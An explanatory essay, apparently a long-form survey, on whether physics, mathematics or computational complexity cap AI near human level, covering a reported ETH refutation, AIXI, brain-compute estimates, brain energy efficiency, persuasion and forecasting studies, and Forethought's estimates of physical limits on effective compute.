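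The exponential time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof of this in October, with a version for the proof checker Lean, and that Anthropic then released its own. Genewein and colleagues list these results only as "candidate refutations", but a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass worked out the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT extensively to explore proof approaches.

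OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem in about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's two methods with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The two rules share switch 2, so a computer cannot deal with them separately.

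The method gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3 as a number T goes from 0 to 1. The count becomes 5 − 2T, which is the real count only at T = 0. At T = 1 the rules share no switches, so the computer can multiply two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. It also calculates the line's slope, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get the real count, 5. With many switches, the line becomes a curve and the computer needs more points on it, but it can still avoid trying every setting.

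None of this makes real problems easier to solve. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof of OpenAI's faster method. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, they found that the method is guaranteed to be faster than trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for any computer to write down. Fortnow adds that the method doesn't improve on the best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, considers complexity theory a prime example of mathematicians solving the puzzles a theory creates and forgetting the problem it was meant to address.

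Most conclusions drawn from ETH also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out algorithms whose exponent grows like n^0.99 or any other power of n below 1. For the salesman's problem on a flat map, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, or n^0.5, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and predictions about AI that depend on such assumptions are less secure than those based on Turing's theorem.

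### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues use complexity theory to argue that nobody can produce human-like AI by learning from data, because doing so would take an infeasible amount of computation. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they do not claim that such a machine is impossible.

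They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she wants. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her method has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

The proof compares this task with one already known to be NP-hard. In that task, a computer receives examples and must decide which of two descriptions fits them: either some short program predicts them perfectly, or no short program does better than chance. If the engineer had an efficient method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score above chance would show that the first description was correct, and a score no better than chance would point to the second. She could then solve an NP-hard problem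 efficiently, which most researchers believe is impossible. The argument does not depend on ETH, only on a weaker assumption close to P ≠ NP.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard examples can follow any pattern, including patterns constructed to defeat learning, while human behaviour follows particular ones. He argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for each learning system's built-in biases, which make some patterns much easier for it to learn than others.

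The objection is convincing. An efficient method for predicting human behaviour would not have to work on every conceivable set of data, just as a delivery company does not have to plan routes for every conceivable map. The theorem's standard is also very low. Today's language models produce human-like responses to written text far more often than chance would, which suggests that human behaviour is not one of the hard cases. If its underlying assumption is true, the theorem does still show that no efficient method can learn everything.

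### Chaos

Prediction can fail even when the laws are known exactly. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a number he had rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while and then became completely different. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles in time D, a forecast that starts with an error δ stays useful until the error reaches the largest acceptable size, Δ. That takes

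t = D × log₂(Δ / δ)

Measuring ten times as precisely adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times, however good the measurement was before.

Jacques Laskar's 1989 calculations showed, for example, that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, about the distance to the Sun, after 100 million. If astronomers reduced the initial error to 1.5 metres, the forecast would last 110 million years instead of 100 million. To reach 200 million, they would have to know the Earth's position to within 1.5 billionths of a metre, about ten times the width of an atom.

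Weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) estimated that reducing today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend day-to-day weather forecasts by up to five days. It put the ultimate limit at about two weeks.

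The same limit applies to a more intelligent forecaster, though human forecasters may not be close to it yet. Chaos also leaves some predictions possible. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A system that can act needs to predict even less. A pilot can correct the plane's course after each gust, so she doesn't have to predict them all.

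### An upper bound on intelligence

It is also possible to define the most intelligent agent and ask whether a computer could run it. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the contributors to *From AGI to ASI*, proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average success across all tasks that a computer can simulate. In each task, the agent acts in an environment and receives observations and numerical rewards. Its score is

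Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The simplest environments count most, since one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

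Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment, each represented by a program, as possible, and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. If it has seen 010101, a short program that repeats "01" outweighs longer ones that print the same six digits and then change. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining programs, taking later actions into account. Genewein and colleagues point out that it needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it gathers information whenever it expects this to increase its later reward.

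No other agent can do better than AIXI on average, but one can do better on a particular task. For example, a chess program with the rules built in would beat an AIXI that still had to learn them.

No computer can run AIXI. To find out which programs fit its observations, it would have to run all of them, and some would calculate forever without producing the next observation. Telling these from programs that are just slow would require solving the halting problem. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs about t × 2^l steps for every action, so a limit of only 100 bits means more than 10³⁰ × t steps. In 2011, a more practical approximation by Joel Veness and colleagues learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man.

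AIXI is not a fully absolute standard. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and because it is not computable, it cannot represent itself or another AIXI, though Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension that addresses this. They also acknowledge the more basic criticism that average performance across all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

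### From theorems to concrete abilities

People face all of these limits too. Unless Penrose is right about the brain, no human can solve the halting problem or prove every truth of arithmetic. No one can find the best route through every possible set of cities either, or predict where the Earth will be in 200 million years. The theorems therefore do not show that machines are less capable than humans.

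Genewein and colleagues list the limits of a superintelligent system in a table, which includes physical law, logic, computational complexity and three more practical constraints. First, the system is ignorant of some things because observations are incomplete and imprecise. Second, matter is difficult to manipulate, because some arrangements of atoms are impossible to build and the others take time and energy. Third, physical processes happen at their own speed, so the system has to wait for the result of any experiment that it cannot simulate accurately enough.

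They say the table does not settle whether AI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. The halting problem is irrelevant to curing ageing, because a cure does not require a program that can analyse every other program. Finding the best combination of drugs might be NP-hard, but patients need only one that works. Chaos might make it impossible to predict the state of every cell decades ahead, but doctors could examine patients regularly and adjust the treatment. The need to wait for experiments is a more serious obstacle. Without a reliable simulation or an early sign of success, it would take decades to confirm that a treatment adds 20 years to human life.

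## Must AI stop near human level?

No known law of physics or theorem of mathematics sets a limit at the level of a human being. People who expect AI to pass that level usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system that produces general intelligence on about 20 watts.
2. A machine can in principle do what the brain does.
3. Evolution did not build the best possible brain.
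4. Engineers can copy, speed up and enlarge a digital system, which they cannot do with a brain.

If the first two are true, human-level AI is possible. The other two are reasons to think that machines could go further.

### A working example on 20 watts

The human brain perceives, remembers, thinks and controls movement on about 20 watts, according to *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026). A whole person uses about 100 watts, and a single Rubin GPU uses 18 times as much. *But won't we run out of data*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats even the 100-watt figure as proof that a general intelligence can run on the power of a large light bulb.

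People also prove that a mind can learn from less data than GPT-3 did. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) estimated that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, while OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion. Using the scaling laws of the time, he projected that such a model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance.

Lloyd and Reilly think such comparisons leave out most of the brain's training. By their estimate, living things have performed at least 10⁵⁰ chemical operations since life began, and natural selection worked on the results. But a brain can inherit very little information from that process, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte. A good design for a learner can be short even if finding it takes an enormous search.

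The claim that a machine could do what the brain does rests on the physical Church–Turing hypothesis, which David Deutsch formulated in 1985. Under this hypothesis, a universal quantum computer can efficiently simulate any structure found in nature. Lloyd and Reilly write that, as far as physicists now understand, this holds for every quantum system of limited size and energy, which includes the brain. The hypothesis is still a conjecture, and Penrose has tried to find an exception by arguing from Gödel's theorem.

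Today's AI runs on ordinary computers, which could be far too slow to imitate a brain that relied on delicate quantum effects. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects in neurons would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long, so few neuroscientists expect quantum effects of this kind to matter for thought.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman raised a different objection in 2022. An animal notices new uses for the things around it, and nobody could list all those uses in advance. They argue that an algorithm can never notice new uses, because it works only within the possibilities its designers gave it. But if a computer can simulate an animal's brain and body, the simulated animal will notice new uses too. The objection also fits hand-written programs better than neural networks, whose designers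 do not list the possibilities. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Stiefel and Coggan doubt that superintelligence can run on present chips, but they also reject the view that only living organisms can reach a high level of thought.

### How much computation does the brain do?

Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) gives the most widely used estimate of how many FLOP per second would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. He wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

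His main method counts the signals that neurons send each other. A neuron fires by sending an electrical spike along its fibre to the synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at each synapse:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

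A separate calculation gives the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and models of neuron firing use between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron. The brain also learns by changing its synapses, and it sends slower chemical signals. Carlsmith guesses that these would not add much computation, because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

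One of Carlsmith's other checks was to scale up from a task that computers can already do. An image-recognition network that classifies ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls the inputs to this calculation "very made-up". Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives higher figures, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

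Carlsmith also used Landauer's limit to estimate that an ideal computer erasing bits on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ 8-bit FLOP per second. A machine could need more than this to match the brain, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

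Other researchers get different results by counting different things. Lloyd and Reilly count every neurotransmitter molecule that a synapse releases or binds. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) count the firing patterns that groups of simulated neurons can produce.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Spikes at synapses and neurons' decisions to fire | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
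| Carlsmith | Image recognition, scaled up to the brain | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Ma and Guo | Firing patterns in a model of groups of neurons | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Neurotransmitter molecules at synapses | 10¹⁹ |

Neuroscientists have not narrowed this range much since 2020. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and says the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer", because it depends on how much of the cell's activity one includes.

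The estimates are also of how much is enough, which can be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

One Rubin GPU performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 17 times Carlsmith's best guess, and six of them exceed the top of his main range. Memory is a tighter constraint. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take several hundred to several thousand GPUs, which is still a small part of a large data centre. On these figures, developers already have machines that could run a human-level mind. They lack the software, and training it takes far more computation than running it.

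### Is the brain already near the limit?

If evolution had brought the brain close to the best that physics allows, human level might be a natural stopping place. Cannell defends a version of this view, arguing that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a conventional computer of its size. In that case, engineers who match the brain will have used up most of the available improvement, which makes a sudden leap beyond human level less likely.

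His calculation starts from the energy needed to hold a bit reliably, which he puts at up to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 55 times Landauer's limit. He then treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long and assumes that sending a signal takes that much energy in each segment. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules per bit for every millimetre of wire, which is close to what real chips use. Elaborate error correction would lower it to about 10. The same method gives about a watt for the brain's long wiring. Synapses add up to another watt if each works as an analogue multiplier that moves about 100,000 charged particles at a time. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so there seems to be little energy left to save.

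*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of the argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. An 8-bit multiplication can be digital rather than analogue, and could then in theory dissipate thousands of times less energy. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

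The dispute led to a small prize contest, which Cannell helped to fund. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes one participant's counterexample, an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. If a transmitter feeds one watt into the cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's figure of 10. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, explained that the row of segments is the wrong picture because the voltage in a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so the segments do not copy the bit from one to the next. The organiser, who had given a talk in support of Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical" of them.

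Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away their signal energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Limited to those computers, his claim is defensible as one about near-term engineering, but it is not a law of thermodynamics.

Ma and Guo go further than Cannell and calculate that the brain runs at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit. They simulated small groups of neurons, counted the repeating patterns of activity that different starting conditions produced, and extended the result to 86 billion neurons. The count includes every pattern the model can produce, whether or not a living brain could use it. Real neurons are noisy, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out, and noise makes many similar patterns impossible to tell apart. If the brain instead does the equivalent of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it is about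 a million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Most of the disagreement about the brain's efficiency is therefore about what to count as an operation.

Even a perfectly efficient brain would not limit machines to human level, because machines can use more energy. A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains with birds, which fly a long way per calorie. Airliners are less efficient, but they burn far more fuel and cross the Atlantic faster. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 5 million brains. A participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considered AI systems that each use 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain. Five terawatts, which the participant says is slightly more than the world produces, would run 250 million of them.

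Stiefel and Coggan think energy is a much greater obstacle. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need on present chips by multiplying four numbers:

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

They start from the 12 watts one brain uses and multiply by how much less efficient they think computers are. They multiply again by the number of people alive, since a superintelligence would have to surpass humanity as a whole, and by 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing a single person would still take about 800 times US capacity.

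The argument depends almost entirely on the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, whose supercomputer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity among 10 million neurons in biological detail. That factor reflects the energy needed to imitate cells, but a machine can do the same task without imitating them. A pocket calculator multiplies with a tiny fraction of the energy that simulating a mathematician's neurons would take. Stiefel and Coggan reply that no clever program could replace the brain's complexity. But if Carlsmith's best guess is right, the brain is only about five times as efficient as a Rubin GPU.

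There are also direct reasons to think that evolution left room for improvement. Carlsmith notes that a brain has to fit a limited volume and energy supply, grow from a short genome, and work with slow and unreliable parts. Evolution can modify a design but cannot start from scratch, and it did not select for skill at physics or programming. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that humans were the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and that the first species to cross that threshold is unlikely to be far above it.

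### Copies, speed and size

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital systems gain as computers improve. These systems can take in several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than a person, and move to better hardware. Developers can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, whereas each human expert has to learn from scratch. Copies can also pool what they learn, though a system can't always learn how to act by observing another's experience.

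If each human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's best guess, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre could run about 700,000 such minds at once with perfect use of its chips. At the top of his main range of estimates, it could run 7,000.

Many copies of an AI system working together are not necessarily more intelligent than one. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and some work has to be done in sequence. If that is true of a tenth of a project, even a million copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. But human organisations face the same problems and still achieve things that no individual could. This is why Genewein and colleagues are more confident about collectives of AI systems than about single ones.

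Turning chip speed into faster thinking is hard. Chips switch about a million times as fast as neurons fire, but Cannell does not expect machines to think a million times as fast as people. He estimates that holding a brain-sized network in memory would have taken about 1,000 GPUs in 2021. Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, but not one copy 1,000 times faster, because they would spend most of their time moving data. This is a limit of present designs. AI agents that are only a few times faster than people can also work without sleep.

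Large capacity might even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, that people form deep concepts because they can communicate so little of what they think. They have to simplify to understand others and explain themselves, while a machine without this limit may never need to simplify. Models seem to pick up human concepts from human text, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that solves the problem.

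### Does intelligence depend on its setting?

François Chollet, a researcher known for designing puzzles that test AI, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that no intelligence is general, because every mind is fitted to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope. A genius born 10,000 years ago could not have discovered relativity, because most of the intelligence people use is stored outside their heads, in language, books and tools. On this view, a better brain alone would not lead to much greater abilities.

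Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no way of guessing the next toss is better than another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to go far beyond human level, replied that the real world is not an average over all possible worlds. It has regularities that hold everywhere, and a mind that is good at finding them can use them in new settings. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have travelled to the Moon. Chimpanzees raised among humans learn much less than human children do in the same surroundings, so the brain matters as well as the environment.

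This reply is persuasive against a ceiling, but Chollet's argument still gives a reason to expect slower progress, because a new mind has to wait for data, tools and experiments. The argument does not explain why progress should stop at the human level, and an AI system can use the same books and tools as people. Chollet himself does not think machines must stop short of that level, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build AGI.

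His own tests also show how quickly AI can improve at unfamiliar problems. When the second version of his ARC puzzles appeared in March 2025, leading models solved only a few per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, compared with about 60% for the average human test-taker. The puzzles are small and have definite answers, so the scores are weak evidence about messier work.

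A related worry is that a system trained on human text can only imitate humans. The Go program AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem in 2017 by learning entirely from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won. Proof checkers can likewise verify results in mathematics, where AI has already found results that people had failed to find. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Where no reliable check exists, developers depend more on human examples and judgements, so a limit near human level seems more plausible.

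### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines far surpass people at chess but think few real-world tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

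Forecasting has a natural ceiling because some events are uncertain even to someone who uses all the available evidence. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score. Suppose that the evidence supports nothing better than a 70% chance. The best possible forecaster will then score, on average,

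0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

and no amount of intelligence can lower this without new evidence.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about future events in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with a tested record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the rate of improvement that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in another forecasting contest that year, the Metaculus Summer Cup.

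Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will forecast much better than people, so merely matching human forecasters would not refute them. Models would have to improve well beyond a score of 0.081, and nobody knows how close that is to the best possible score. Their prediction is plausible for single elections, where good forecasters already use most of the public evidence. It is less plausible for forecasting as a whole, because a system that matched the best people on a million questions a day would be far more capable than any team of them.

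Evidence already suggests that AI need not stop near human level at persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer their answers. When arguing for wrong answers, human partners lowered the quiz-takers' accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the model lowered it by about 15. The quiz-takers lost money by listening, so they were persuaded against their own interests. But little was at stake, and the human persuaders were participants without special training.

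A much larger study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, so the models of that time had not yet reached their limit. The same techniques tended to make their statements less accurate. The study did not compare the models with professional campaigners. Nobody has shown that AI can talk most people into something seriously harmful to themselves, and people's resistance could set a limit on persuasion that greater intelligence does little to raise.

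### What experts have said

In 2017, AI researchers and others who had met at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles. One is that, because experts have no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This leaves open whether such limits exist. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) found that the experts she interviewed agreed with the principle for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy wanted to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do, while Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want artificial limits on AI's benefits. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed as a scientist, but worried that the principle would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses.

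In a 2024 *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors made the stronger claim that there is no fundamental reason for AI progress to slow or halt at human level. They pointed out that AI had already surpassed humans in some games and in predicting the shapes of proteins. They added that machines can work faster and absorb more knowledge than people, and can run in millions of copies.

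Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, from June 2026, gives similar reasons for thinking that AI is unlikely to stop near human level. Genewein and colleagues add an argument from AIXI, the ideal agent, which combines a universal predictor with planning. Training a large model to predict text can count as a rough approximation of that predictor. They take this as some support for the idea that present methods could lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental obstacle. They say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive, and think that present methods could still soon show basic shortcomings.

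A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in 2025, seems at first to contradict these statements. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded thought that scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

The question was about a method. A researcher can think that larger language models will not be enough and still expect another design to succeed. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to organise the AAAI report, holds both views. He told Live Science that present networks represent concepts so inefficiently that they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he pointed out that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. He also co-wrote the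 *Science* paper, in which he and his co-authors see no fundamental reason for AI to stop at human level.

Some of the evidence that respondents gave Live Science is now out of date. They cited benchmark scores that had stopped rising and the absence of GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its successors have far exceeded those scores. The 76% may still be right, because much of the improvement came from training models to reason through problems, which the respondents considered promising. That training also makes "scaling up" a less exact description of what developers now do.

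The best-known surveys of AI researchers have not included a direct question about whether physics imposes a ceiling near human level. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom probably came closest in 2012 and 2013, when they asked experts to assume that human-level machines existed and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10% and 75%. Someone who believed in a physical ceiling at human level would have answered zero to both.

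## How much could AI improve before physical limits bind?

Even if neither physics nor mathematics stops AI near human level, there are limits further out. In March 2025 Forethought estimated how much AI could improve before reaching them, measured in effective compute. Developers can raise effective compute by writing better software, designing better chips, or making more chips and supplying them with energy. Forethought estimated how far each could go if physics were the only constraint, ignoring human ones such as regulation.

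| Source of improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² | 12 | 12 |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 3 × 10⁶ | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 3 × 10⁵ | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | a further 10⁹ | 9 | 32 |

Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add, which gives the totals of 23 and 32. If chips improve only as far as present technology allows, by about 2 orders instead of 6, the totals fall to 19 and 28. Forethought also rounds down 3 × 10⁶ (6.5 orders) and 3 × 10⁵ (5.5 orders), but this hardly matters because some of the other steps are far less certain.

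### Software

The software figure is the largest on Earth and the least secure. Forethought starts from the computation that a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain leads to the same number, since 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, is 10²⁴. Forethought then compares this with GPT-6, which did not yet exist. It assumed that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave 10²⁹ FLOP:

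10²⁹ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁵

By this comparison, GPT-6 needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so better software could cut that computation by at least the same factor.

The brain isn't the best possible learner either. Forethought points out that people spend little of their time on focused study, and that a developer could choose much better material than everyday life provides. The wide differences in ability between people also suggest that better learning algorithms than the brain's are possible. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that such gains could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to between 9 and 15. Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

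The comparison with GPT-6 measures the room for improvement only if the finished model is about as capable as an adult. Forethought instead assumes that each of GPT-6's computations is as useful as one of the brain's. If that were true, GPT-6 would already learn as efficiently as a person, and the gap would be zero.

Both numbers in the division are also uncertain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, would put a lifetime's learning at 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP and the gap at 3 to 7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so its training probably used less than 10²⁹ FLOP. If it used 10²⁷, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

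The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude rest on guesses about learners that nobody has built. If the full 12 orders were achievable, developers could match a 10²⁹-FLOP model with a training run of 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single Rubin GPU performs in about six seconds. At the usual six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, that would train a billion-parameter model on about 17 million fragments, or roughly 120 books. An older person has taken in about 800 times as many words, by Cannell's estimate. A better method need not follow the six-FLOP rule, but there is no evidence yet that so little computation can produce a generally capable system.

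### Chips

Forethought measures progress in chips by the number of FLOP they perform per joule. Its 2 orders for present technology come from Ho and colleagues, whose central limit for CMOS chips was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. To compare this with NVIDIA's H100 at 16 bits, they divide by 16, because multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much work:

4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule

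2.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 207

They give a 50% chance that energy efficiency will stop improving by this point. Their estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. By the same scaling, the limit for 8-bit arithmetic is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, or roughly 120 times the efficiency of a Rubin GPU. The estimate excludes chips that compute with light, use analogue signals, or do arithmetic inside memory, any of which might exceed the estimated limits.

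Most past gains came from shrinking transistors, the switches from which chips are made. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* explains why this has to end. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and at some size the random motion of heat can flip it. The paper cites an estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, although other materials would allow smaller gates. Manufacturers face another limit because they print circuits with light, which cannot draw details much smaller than its wavelength. Researchers in China have reported making a 0.34-nanometre transistor in the laboratory, but a chip needs billions of them.

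Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that work in parallel, explain almost all the progress in performance. The paper assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, and that designers can then add cores only until each core has the minimum number of transistors it needs to work. In its projection, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in about 2033. A GPU would then perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

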